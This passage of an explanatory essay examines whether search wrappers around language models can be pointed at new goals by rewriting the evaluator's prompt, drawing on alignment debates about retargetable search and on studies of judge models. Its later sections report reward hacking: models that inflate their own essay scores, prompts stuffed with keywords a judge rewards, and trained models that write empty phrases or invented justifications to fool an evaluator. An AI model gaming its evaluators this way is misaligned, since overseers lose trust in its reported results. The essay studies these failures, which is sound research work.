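johnswentworth also rejects the idea that search means producing whole plans and throwing out the bad ones. Someone with a full calendar who needs groceries starts by finding a free hour, and then picks whichever shop is near their other appointments. The tightest constraint rules out most plans before the person has considered any of them in detail. In a reply to a commenter, he adds that generating and discarding candidates works for small subproblems but scales very badly to large ones. A wrapper such as Tree of Thoughts does generate and discard candidates, one step at a time, so it depends on the proposer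 to narrow the options.

Some commenters thought the definition was too broad. Oliver Sourbut pointed out that it seems to include the standard formula for fitting a line to data, which accepts any dataset and returns the best fit without comparing alternatives. Sourbut would reserve the word "search" for processes that weigh proposals. A language model that writes a good plan in one pass, for any of a wide range of goals, also meets the definition.

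### Redirecting a search inside a model

In a companion post, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), johnswentworth proposes using retargetability to make AI systems safe. The proposal assumes that a trained system contains a general-purpose search and an internal concept of something worth aiming at, such as what the user intends. With good enough interpretability tools, researchers would locate both and make the concept the goal of the search. This would remove the risk that training had given the system some other goal, but people would still have to choose the right concept.

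It is an open question whether models contain such a search. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied a model that reasons in hidden numerical states instead of words. They decoded its answer probabilities at each step as it worked on multiple-choice questions. The model typically spread its probability over several answers and then came to favour one, and in 32% of cases it backtracked. This is evidence of a search among answers, but it doesn't show that the search has a separate, replaceable goal.

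A wrapper avoids this difficulty because its search loop is ordinary code and at least part of its goal is in readable prompts. But the main objection to the proposal also applies to wrappers.

### The objection about heuristics

In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Rohin Shah argued that replacing the goal might leave most of the problem unsolved. No system can compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten, or a million, and then most of the work is generating them. If the system used A*, someone would have to change the heuristic as well as the goal, and Shah expected a powerful system's heuristics to be highly specific to its goal.

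johnswentworth replied that a search can generate heuristics automatically by relaxing the problem, which means ignoring some of its constraints. In a maze, ignoring the walls makes the shortest path a straight line. Its length is a useful estimate of the remaining distance for any start and exit. He also argued that heuristics tend to depend on the environment more than on the goal. A shortage of free time, for example, affects plans for meetings, holidays and exercise alike.

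Suppose A* is searching a large open grid for an exit ten squares east of the start, moving one square at a time in four directions. It always extends the square with the lowest total of steps taken so far and estimated steps remaining. Someone then moves the exit to ten squares west of the start and updates the goal test.

| Estimate of the remaining distance | Squares extended before reaching the new exit |
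|---|---|
| Steps to the new exit, ignoring obstacles | 10 |
| No estimate | at least 181 |
| Steps to the old exit, ignoring obstacles | at least 371 |

If the heuristic is a formula that takes the exit's position as an input, it updates along with the goal. If it is a stored table of distances to the old exit, the search still succeeds eventually, but it does more than twice as much work as a search with no heuristic, and it would fail if limited to 100 squares.

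Shah then distinguished two designs. In one, a larger system formulates subgoals and heuristics and passes them to a search subroutine. Shah thought the hard part of alignment would then lie in the larger system. In the other, the whole system is a search with one permanent goal, and training strongly favors filling it with heuristics for that goal. johnswentworth had something like the subroutine in mind, but with most of the subgoals and heuristics generated inside the search. People would replace the goal only in the outermost call, and the search would still set its own subgoals. Shah accepted that a trained system could have this design and saw no strong reason the proposal would fail if it did, but he still expected real systems to be tuned to their training domains, with search playing a minor role.

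Mark Xu made a related objection using the chess program Stockfish. Its search could pursue another goal, such as having as many pawns as possible, but its methods for judging positions are designed to predict who will win. Its tables of solved endgames would be useless for the new goal, and someone would have to compute new ones. (Taken literally, Xu's goal is to maximise the largest number of pawns the player ever has, which is eight from the first move, but keeping as many pawns as possible would make the same point.) Evan R. Murphy replied that finding a search's target would be valuable even if nobody could redirect the search, because developers could retrain the model until it had the target they wanted.

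### How the definition applies to a wrapper

In a wrapper, the proposer does the work Shah worried about, and the evaluator supplies the heuristic. When both are language models, there is some reason to side with johnswentworth. The arithmetic a model has learned is as useful for making 36 as for making 24, and a model can often derive a new heuristic from a description of the goal. For example, it may rate 1, 2 and 3 as too small to make 24, but can rate them as sufficient if the target becomes 6.

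But a wrapper may contain other material specific to the old goal, such as the worked examples in the Tree of Thoughts prompts. If the examples show how to judge whether three numbers can make 24, replacing "24" only in the instructions leaves the model with examples for the old target.

Ordinary wrappers, which just extend and score partial solutions, are only partly recursive because they never change their goal. In the Game of 24, each equation leaves a smaller puzzle that the code handles in the same way, but the target is always 24. A fully recursive wrapper could set a subgoal, such as making 6 from 4 and 10, run a separate search for it and use the result in the main search.

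### Where the goal can be

A wrapper can hold its goal in several places at once. Suppose a wrapper writes the fastest programs it can, and its owner now wants programs that use as little memory as possible. The table shows what could go wrong if the owner forgot to update the goal in one place.

| Place | How it specifies speed | Possible effect of leaving it unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer's prompt | It asks for the next part of a fast program | The search chooses the most compact of several designs meant for speed |
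| Evaluator's prompt | It asks how fast the finished program will be | The search drops compact designs that run slowly |
| Evaluator's weights | Training used programs labelled by speed | The scores favour speed even if the prompt asks about memory |
| The code's rule for choosing and stopping | It stops at the first program that finishes within a second | The search ends before it finds a more compact program |
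| External goal test | It times the finished program | The system rejects a compact program for being slow |

Several of these places are easy to miss. The rule for choosing may use more than the evaluator's score, as in the beam search by Xie and colleagues, which gave half the weight to the proposer's own probabilities. The problem statement at the start of each partial solution can also contain the goal, so an evaluator instructed to judge memory use might be given a problem statement that specifies speed.

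The proposer's weights can also limit the search, just as a stated goal can. A model that has mostly learned to write fast programs may keep doing so when its prompt asks for compact ones.

### A new goal or a new problem

Wrappers routinely handle new problems. The 100 test puzzles in the Game of 24 had different numbers, but the goal was always to make 24. A high score on them therefore shows that the search generalises across starting points, but it is not evidence that the same wrapper could reach a different target, such as 36.

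The definition by johnswentworth accepts "a problem or goal", and in the route-finding example both the start and the destination can change. For a wrapper, it helps to separate changes of problem from changes of goal. A new goal can change which answers to the same problem are correct. With the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) is correct if the target is 24 but wrong if it is 36, while 4 + 9 + 10 + 13 is correct only for 36. Changing the numbers but keeping the target leaves the standard for a correct answer unchanged.

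### Redirection without search

A language model without search can also switch its target from 24 to 36 when its prompt changes. So a system is not necessarily searching just because its answers change after such an edit, and even if it does search, the search may have contributed nothing to the change.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give a formal definition that makes this clear. Suppose a decision rule takes a parameter θ, such as a list of how desirable each outcome is, and P(A | θ) is the probability that it chooses an outcome in the set A. The rule is retargetable from A to B if there is one way of rearranging the parameter, φ, such that

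```
whenever  P(A | θ) > P(B | θ),
then      P(B | φ(θ)) > P(A | φ(θ))
```

Their example is a simplified game of Pac-Man with three outcomes: dying to a ghost, eating a cherry or eating an apple. Let A be the ghost and B the two fruits. A rule that picks the most desirable outcome is retargetable from A to B, since swapping the values of the ghost and the cherry redirects it. A rule that reads a number from 1 to 6 and picks the ghost only when the number is 1 also qualifies, because swapping 1 and 2 redirects it. Choosing among the three outcomes at random qualifies too, because the condition requires a redirecting swap only when a rule favours the ghost over the two fruits together, and random choice never does. A rule that always picks the ghost doesn't qualify, because no swap redirects it.

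Turner and Tadepalli wanted a broad definition so they could prove that many kinds of decision-maker tend to keep their options open. The definition is too broad for a wrapper. It depends only on which outcome a rule favours, so a lookup table can satisfy it. We also want to know how well the system achieves the new goal and how much of that success comes from the search.

### A test with four conditions

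A direct test is to change the goal in the proposer's prompt and the evaluator's prompt separately, keep everything else the same, and score every final answer by the new goal.

| Goal in the proposer's prompt | Goal in the evaluator's prompt | What the success rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | How often a search for the old goal achieves the new one by accident |
| Old | New | How far selection alone can redirect the search |
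| New | Old | How often steps towards the new goal survive selection for the old one |
| New | New | What the wrapper achieves when both prompts agree |

Suppose the success rates, from top to bottom, are 5%, 35%, 25% and 65%. Changing both prompts gains 60 percentage points, and changing only the evaluator's prompt gains 30, half of the full gain. If changing only the evaluator's prompt produced nearly the full gain, the goal would effectively be in that prompt.

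The shared problem statement and the stopping rule could both spoil the test. The statement shouldn't mention either goal, or some calls will contain both. The stopping rule shouldn't depend on the goal, because if the search continues until it makes 24, changing the target in the evaluator's prompt to 36 can hardly succeed. Stopping at a fixed depth avoids this.

The test also needs a comparison without search, in which the model gets the new goal in its prompt and writes an answer. If this succeeds 40% of the time and search with the edited evaluator prompt succeeds 35% of the time, the edit works less well than asking the model directly. Best-of-N with both new prompts and equal compute would show how much the tree adds.

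A perfect evaluator would not prevent such a result. Suppose the new goal requires three particular steps, and the proposer writes each with 30% probability when its prompt names the new goal but only 5% when the prompt names the old one. The search considers five candidates at each depth, and the evaluator always recognises the right one.

| Method | Chance of achieving the new goal |
|---|---|
| Search, new goal in both prompts | 58% |
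| Search, new goal only in the evaluator's prompt | 1.2% |
| One answer without search, new goal in the prompt | 2.7% |

The result depends heavily on how much the old prompt lowers the probability of the necessary steps. If the probability falls only to 20%, a search that changes only the evaluator's prompt succeeds 30% of the time, far more often than a single answer from the model with the new prompt.

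### Degrees of retargetability

Systems can be more or less retargetable. In the essay *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint judges this by whether a microscopic change can give a system a new target while it continues to optimise. Changing a few memory registers can make a robot carry a vase to a different place, but no such change will make a ball roll to a different part of a valley. A living tree is in between, because growing leaves of another shape would require the same genetic change in all its cells. By this standard, a wrapper that needs one new sentence is more retargetable than one that needs new worked examples, a new scoring rule and a retrained evaluator.

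The range of goals also matters. A wrapper that can make any whole number from 1 to 100 has a wider range than one that can only make 24, but both are narrow compared with one that can also look for the shortest expression or write a story containing the four numbers. The evaluator has to make a different kind of judgement for each of these added goals, and the proposer also has to suggest different steps for the story.

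Finally, a system may accept a new goal but pursue it badly. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in reply to Xu that a redirected AI could be less efficient at its new goal and still do well enough. Xu answered that efficiency matters even under moderate competition, and expected the loss to be more like having to use an older generation of machine learning than like a tenfold slowdown. How much loss is acceptable depends on the use. For a wrapper, the loss can be measured as the gap in performance between changing only the evaluator's prompt and changing every part that contains the goal.

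## Whether rewriting the evaluator's prompt is enough

The case for editing only the evaluator's prompt rests on three premises:

1. The proposer offers steps that serve the new goal.
2. The evaluator applies the new wording.
3. The evaluator's scores stay tied to the goal when the search selects for high scores.

If all three hold, the search will keep the steps that lead to the new goal and drop the others.

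There is some support for the view that rewriting the evaluator's prompt is enough. The 2026 survey by Wei and colleagues explains that a reward in reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, while a reward in search only guides the work on one problem. Since search leaves the model as it was, a new prompt doesn't have to overcome any training on the old one. *PReMISE* (2026), a framework for auditing the rubrics used by judge models, treats the same judge with two different rubrics as two different evaluators.

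However, if the reward never changes the model, the proposer will keep writing the same kinds of steps, so the first premise is the easiest to violate.

### Steps that serve the new goal

Suppose a wrapper starts with the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 5 and has written 3 − 2 = 1, which leaves 1, 4 and 5. The proposer suggests two possible next steps, 5 + 1 = 6 and 4 + 1 = 5.

| Next step | Numbers left | Can make 24? | Can make 25? | Can make 21? |
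|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 1 = 6 | 4, 6 | yes, 4 × 6 | no | no |
| 4 + 1 = 5 | 5, 5 | no | yes, 5 × 5 | no |
| 4 × 5 = 20, not proposed | 1, 20 | no | no | yes, 20 + 1 |

An evaluator prompted to rate the chance of making 24 keeps the first proposed step. Changing only the target in its prompt to 25 makes it keep the second instead. But if the target is 21, neither step can lead to it, so no wording of the evaluator's prompt can make the search succeed from this state.

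The example works for 24 and 25 because the proposer's list includes moves that can lead to each. That is more likely when the proposer's prompt names no target, as in Tree of Thoughts, but a proposer without a target can also miss a move the search needs. There are 18 possible moves from 1, 4 and 5, counting both orders of subtraction and division, and only one of them can still lead to 24. If the proposer listed eight of the 18 at random, it would include that move 44% of the time. Naming the target in the proposer's prompt could raise that chance, but would also make the wrapper harder to redirect by editing the evaluator alone.

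At the other extreme, suppose the evaluator is prompted to look for a sonnet while the proposer is prompted to write the next paragraph of a prose story. Every candidate is prose. If the evaluator votes for the best of five, it may pick the most lyrical paragraph, and the search will return a lyrical story. If the code instead drops every candidate that scores below a threshold, the search will return nothing. A more accurate evaluator doesn't help, because the proposer never or almost never produces the steps it should reward.

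Most real edits fall between these cases. Someone might want a program that uses less memory, or a proof that a beginner can follow. The proposer already writes such things some of the time, and how well selection works depends on how often it does.

### Whether the evaluator applies the new wording

Models respond to stated criteria. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 50 written principles, such as favouring clear language without jargon. Ten language models wrote answers that tried to follow each principle. Four strong models then ranked the answers, and people checked the rankings on which those four models agreed. The table shows how often each evaluator ranked a pair of answers correctly.

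| Evaluator | Type | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything 8B | Trained to follow principles | 81.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Prompted | 80.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted | 72.8% |
| FsfairX | Trained on ordinary preferences | 71.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | Prompted | 71.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | Prompted | 64.3% |

Much of this agreement may have little to do with the principles. FsfairX, a conventional reward model trained on one fixed set of human preferences, did as well as a prompted Qwen3 8B. Answers that follow a principle well are probably often better in general too. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also helped produce the rankings used as the answer key, which may have inflated their scores.

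RewardAnything started as Qwen3 8B and gained over 10 points from training on 150 other principles. Its accuracy fell to 73.9% when it had to judge without writing out its reasoning. Yu and colleagues found that principles worked better when they stated clear priorities and structured rules.

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested evaluators with long descriptions of the goal. Its profiles of imaginary users combined values from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs on matters such as religion and authority, with style preferences, such as for brief or wordy answers. The full profile had about 200 statements about values and four about style. Six reward models and prompted judges had to pick which of two answers each user would prefer.

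The best evaluator's accuracy was 42% without a profile, about 75% with the full profile, and above 99% with only the relevant statements. The last figure is so high partly because the researchers kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly when given just the relevant information. Still, the same answers were much harder to judge when the relevant statements were mixed with many others. A short, specific prompt is therefore a better way to redirect a search than a long description of everything the user cares about.

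The evaluators also favored style over values by default. In some pairs, one answer matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style. When the prompt didn't specify which mattered more, all six evaluators chose the style match more often, by an average of 33 percentage points. A search that uses such an evaluator could select for tone when the person running it mainly wanted a change of substance.

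Stating how to resolve conflicts is not always enough either. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) gave judges an explicit rule for comparing answers on five yes-or-no criteria. An answer could win only if it was better on at least one criterion and no worse on any other. If each answer was better on something, the judge had to leave the comparison undecided. Judges sometimes picked a winner anyway. In all 577 cases where they picked the same winner whichever answer came first, they chose the one that met more criteria.

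### Reversing the criterion

A more direct test keeps the answer fixed and reverses the criterion. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) did this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* with 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, for which clinicians wrote criteria specific to each case. They had a language model rewrite each criterion to mean the opposite, then checked the rewrites by hand. The judge was Qwen2.5 7B.

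An answer that passes a criterion should fail the reversed one. The judge changed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for answers written by Gemma and 32.2% for those written by Llama. If this were typical, there would be strong reason to doubt the second premise.

Rewriting the evaluator's prompt may not be enough. In one study, a small model from 2024 often gave the same verdict after researchers reversed the criterion. It was nearly as unresponsive when they kept the criterion and reversed the answer instead, changing its verdict in 37.7% of 493 pairs, so the problem was not limited to changes in the criterion. Some of the unchanged verdicts may have been correct, because an answer that never mentions a drug fails both a criterion that it recommend the drug and a criterion that it advise against it. Even so, the result is a good reason to test a small evaluator on a few reversed criteria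 before trusting it with a new goal.

The numbers in a rubric can affect scores more than they should. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) kept the description of each level but reversed the numbering, so the highest number no longer meant the best answer. After the researchers converted the scores back to the original scale, agreement with the original scores had not improved in any of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. The paper concludes that judges respond to the numbers as well as the descriptions. Someone rewriting a prompt to ask for less of something should probably keep 10 as the best score and change the descriptions.

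Revision can fix a bad evaluator prompt. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) used a judge to assess how well a language model facilitated group discussions. With the first rubric, the judge's agreement with human annotators was only 0.29 after correcting for chance. The researchers examined the disagreements and found that the annotators considered the state of the conversation before judging an action. Agreement rose to 0.70 with a revised rubric.

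That figure comes from 50 decisions, and agreement on a small sample can be misleading. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose verdicts exactly matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 software directories used to tune it. With the same prompt, the judge matched only 51.9% of the labels on the full set of 54 repositories. So editing the prompt may take a minute, but checking that the evaluator now measures the right thing requires fresh examples with known verdicts.

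### RAIN: the goal in a self-evaluation prompt

These experiments tested evaluators outside a search. In *RAIN* (Rewindable Auto-regressive Inference), Li, Wei and colleagues (2023) used a tree search with a written goal to make a model's replies safer without training it. The same model wrote the text and judged it, with the goal included in the judging prompt. Each step in the search was a short run of tokens.

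The search closely resembles Monte Carlo tree search, but it scores the text at each new step without first continuing it to the end. The code prompts the model to label the text so far as "harmless", which scores +1, or "harmful", which scores −1. It then repeats the prompt with the answer options swapped and averages the two scores. It uses this average to update the value of every step on the path and, partially, the values of alternatives with a similar meaning. After enough rounds, the code commits to the most-visited first step and begins a new search from there.

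Swapping the options matters because a model may be biased toward option A whatever it stands for. Sharing scores between similar steps reduces the number of evaluations. For example, if "To rob a bank" gets −1, the code also lowers the value of the similar opening "For robbing".

Li and colleagues used the same method for other goals by changing the judging prompt. They had the model judge whether answers were truthful for questions that invite common misconceptions, and whether film reviews were positive.

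| Goal | Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies | LLaMA 7B | 64.4% | 69.3% |
| Harmless replies | LLaMA 30B | 82.2% | 97.0% |
| Truthful answers | LLaMA 2 Chat 13B | 69.2% | 74.1% |
| Positive film reviews | LLaMA 7B | 62.1% | 82.1% |
| Positive film reviews | Vicuna 7B | 64.4% | 89.1% |
| Positive film reviews | Alpaca 7B | 72.5% | 94.4% |

On the harmlessness task, the search took about four times as long as ordinary generation with the larger models, and LLaMA 30B's replies stayed about as helpful. GPT-4 judged whether replies were harmless. In a separate check with LLaMA 2 13B, ten people rated 96.6% of replies harmless with search and 89.5% without it.

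The search also beat a form of best-of-N that used much more computation. When LLaMA 30B wrote 500 replies and kept the one it scored highest, 88.1% were harmless. The same method brought no improvement with LLaMA 7B, more likely because of its weak evaluator. LLaMA 7B judged harmfulness correctly only 52% of the time, close to chance, while LLaMA 30B managed 81%. Li and colleagues instead suggest that the space of possible texts is too large for random sampling, which is doubtful because most single replies were already harmless. The search could average many judgements of related texts, which makes better use of a weak evaluator than picking the top score out of 500.

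The film-review task comes closest to testing a change to the evaluator's prompt alone. The proposer received only the opening words of a review, with no instruction to be positive, so the goal appeared only in the evaluator's prompt. This approach produced gains of 20 to 25 percentage points.

But this was an easy task for the proposer, LLaMA 7B, which wrote a positive review 62.1% of the time without any search. If it wrote two independent reviews for each opening, and the chance of a positive one were the same for every opening, a perfect evaluator would have a positive review to choose about 86% of the time. The search reached 82.1%. This shows that an evaluator's prompt can shift the balance between two common kinds of text, but not that it can direct a search to something the model rarely writes.

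### A web agent with a new goal for every task

In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) built a wrapper whose goal changes with each task. The tasks take place on working copies of shopping, classified advertising, forum and other websites, and a typical instruction is to find the cheapest red Toyota under $2,000. The code inserts each instruction into the evaluator's prompt, along with recent screenshots and the actions taken so far.

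The evaluator classifies the agent's attempt as a success, a failure that is on the right track, or a failure. The code counts these verdicts as 1, 0.5 and 0, and averages 20 of them. The search always continues from the most promising page, with up to five actions per page and a maximum depth of five. Once it finds a page that scores high enough, or has examined 20 pages, it goes to the best page so far.

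With GPT-4o as both proposer and evaluator, adding tree search raised the success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on the 910 tasks of VisualWebArena and from 15.0% to 19.2% on the 812 tasks of WebArena. The search ran on all of these tasks without retraining, which is good evidence that one search can accept many different goals in plain language.

However, the proposer's prompt also gives the user's objective before asking for the next action. Koh and colleagues therefore tested the condition in which both prompts contain the new goal, and their results don't show what would happen if only the evaluator's prompt mentioned the Toyota. Without that instruction, the proposer might click on furniture or open a forum. There are far too many possible clicks and search terms for five suggestions made without the goal to reliably include the right one.

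A smaller experiment on 200 tasks changed the evaluator while keeping GPT-4o as the proposer.

| Evaluator | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None, no search | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o, one judgement per page | 28.5% |
| LLaVA 34B, average of 20 judgements | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o, average of 5 judgements | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o, average of 20 judgements | 37.0% |
| The benchmark's own test of success | 43.5% |

Better evaluation helped, but the search still left more than half of the tasks unfinished even when it used the benchmark's own test as the evaluator. That test doesn't measure partial progress, so a perfect judge of unfinished attempts might do better. The limits on depth and the number of pages also made some tasks impossible to complete.

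Koh and colleagues also compared the search with best-of-N, using the same evaluator. Best-of-N levelled off at about 30% of tasks after seven attempts. The search completed 32% using roughly as much computation as five attempts. The difference was only four tasks, but the search kept improving with a larger budget.

The instruction also didn't specify the whole goal. The evaluator's fixed prompt describes web tasks and what counts as success on them, and Koh and colleagues expect it to be less effective in other fields. A programming agent, for instance, might need an evaluator that reads the output of running code. Switching between these 1,722 web tasks needed only a new instruction, but a new field would require rewriting the fixed part of the evaluator.

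### Whether the scores survive selection

An evaluator can apply a new prompt correctly to ordinary text and still fail in a search, because a search selects text with unusually high scores. Some of that text is good, and some scores high only because the evaluator misjudges it. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system raises its score without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

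In a made-up example, a proposer writes three kinds of solution. Most are ordinary, a tenth are good, and one in a hundred is poor but includes a confident phrase that the evaluator always rewards.

| Kind of solution | Share | Score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89% | 5 | 5 |
| Good | 10% | 8 | 8 |
| Poor, with the rewarded phrase | 1% | 10 | 2 |

The evaluator is right about 99% of the solutions. Best-of-N nevertheless goes wrong when N is large:

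| Solutions sampled | Average score of the chosen one | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| 20 | 8.1 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 9.3 | 4.2 |
| 300 | 9.9 | 2.3 |

At first, more samples mostly add good solutions, but later they make it almost certain that at least one contains the rewarded phrase. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that this rise and fall in true quality is unavoidable for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-N. It proposes tuning how strongly the method selects for the score and stopping near the peak, which in this example means taking about 20 samples.

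A tree search can reach solutions that the evaluator overrates after generating fewer complete solutions, because it selects at every depth. If one step in a hundred contains the rewarded phrase, a search that rates 50 steps will encounter it about 39% of the time.

The search size that gives the best results depends on the evaluator's prompt. A developer who has used one prompt for months may know which phrases lead to wrong scores and how large the search can get before results worsen. A rewritten prompt may have different weaknesses, and the old settings for breadth and budget may be too high.

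### What happens when one model writes and scores

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) compared human ratings of essays with scores from a prompted evaluator that guided their revision. They started with 23 personal essays from college applications. One model played both author and judge. The judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, the author rewrote it, and the process repeated five times. Both roles and the human readers used the same rubric, which covered grammar, depth, detail and style. Each human reader saw only one version of any essay.

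With GPT-3.5, the judge and the readers gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the readers', and in the last round the readers' scores fell while the judge's stayed high. The two agreed closely only on grammar. On the other criteria, the readers' scores stopped improving after one round or fell towards the end. GPT-4 also gave inflated scores, but the gap was smaller and the readers' scores improved in the later rounds.

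The rubric was not the main problem, since a separate copy of GPT-3.5 that scored each essay without seeing the earlier drafts and feedback gave scores close to the readers'. The gap between the judge's scores and the readers' also depended on how many earlier rounds the author and judge could see. It was clear when both saw the same number, and larger with three shared rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

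This experiment used a chain of revisions, not a tree search. Most tree-search wrappers don't give the proposer the evaluator's comments, so it can't adapt its writing to them. That removes one of the experiment's routes to reward hacking. But the proposer and the evaluator usually receive the same partial solution, and if one model plays both roles, it may misinterpret the rubric in the same way each time. Leaving the proposer's justifications out of the evaluator's prompt is an easy precaution where the task allows it.

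*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports a more blatant case. A program repeatedly rewrote an agent's prompt and kept the changes that raised a judge's score. The judge gave higher scores to explanations that contained certain technical keywords. Eventually the program produced a prompt that made the agent start every explanation with a stock passage full of those keywords, which raised the scores but added nothing of substance. Only the prompt changed and the judge stayed fixed, so reward hacking doesn't require changing any model's weights.

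### Stronger pressure in training

Training can apply much more optimization pressure to an evaluator than search does. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3 4B on school mathematics without using the correct answers. After each solution, they prompted the model with "Is the answer correct?" and used the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward.

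At first, this raised accuracy from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching training with the real answers. But when the researchers continued training for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic. Some repeated the final answer many times, and others declared that it was the only logical conclusion.

Adding three other models as evaluators and averaging the results didn't prevent the collapse. The model found empty phrases that most of the evaluators accepted. Showing the evaluator the correct answers to 1% of the training problems prevented most of the damage.

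The experiment used training rather than search, so the collapse doesn't show that a wrapper would fail in the same way. Training changed the proposer until it wrote the deceptive phrases constantly. In a search, the proposer's weights stay fixed, and the code can select such a phrase only if the model happens to write it. A search with a few dozen candidates therefore puts much less optimization pressure on its evaluator. The experiment does show that a prompt can give excellent guidance up to a point and then become actively misleading, without any sign of the change in the scores.

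For a wrapper, an outside check on a few finished solutions serves the same purpose as the 1% of known answers. If the evaluator's average score rises with a larger search budget while the pass rate on that check falls, the search is selecting for the evaluator's mistakes.

### The experiment that is missing

The most direct evidence would come from running a search twice on the same problems and changing only the evaluator's goal. No published experiment of this kind has turned up. *RAIN* used different judging prompts for different goals, but it also used different inputs. In the web agent, both the proposer and the evaluator received the new instruction.

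Rentschler and Roberts changed only the evaluator's question, but again during training. They trained models to write solutions to problems when given the correct answers, then tested them with wrong answers. The model whose evaluator was asked "Is the answer correct?" tended to invent justifications for the wrong answers. Another model, whose evaluator was asked whether the reasoning led logically from the problem to an answer, mostly ignored the wrong answers and solved over 80% of the problems.

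So rewording the evaluator's prompt can be enough to change what a system does. But training has an advantage over search because it adapts the proposer to the new wording, which never reaches the proposer in a search. This adaptation satisfies the first premise as long as the model sometimes writes what the new wording rewards.

An easy first test would be to repeat the film-review experiment from *RAIN* with the same openings, model and search settings, but replace "positive" with "negative" in the judging prompt and its scoring rule. Of LLaMA 7B's reviews, 37.9% were not positive, and some of those were presumably neutral, so the search would have fewer suitable candidates than before. If it still produced mostly negative reviews, the evaluator's prompt would have redirected it towards text the model writes less often.

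Making 25 from the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 5 would be a stricter test, because code can check the result. The target in the evaluator's prompt and its worked examples would change from 24 to 25, while the neutral proposal prompt from Tree of Thoughts would stay the same.
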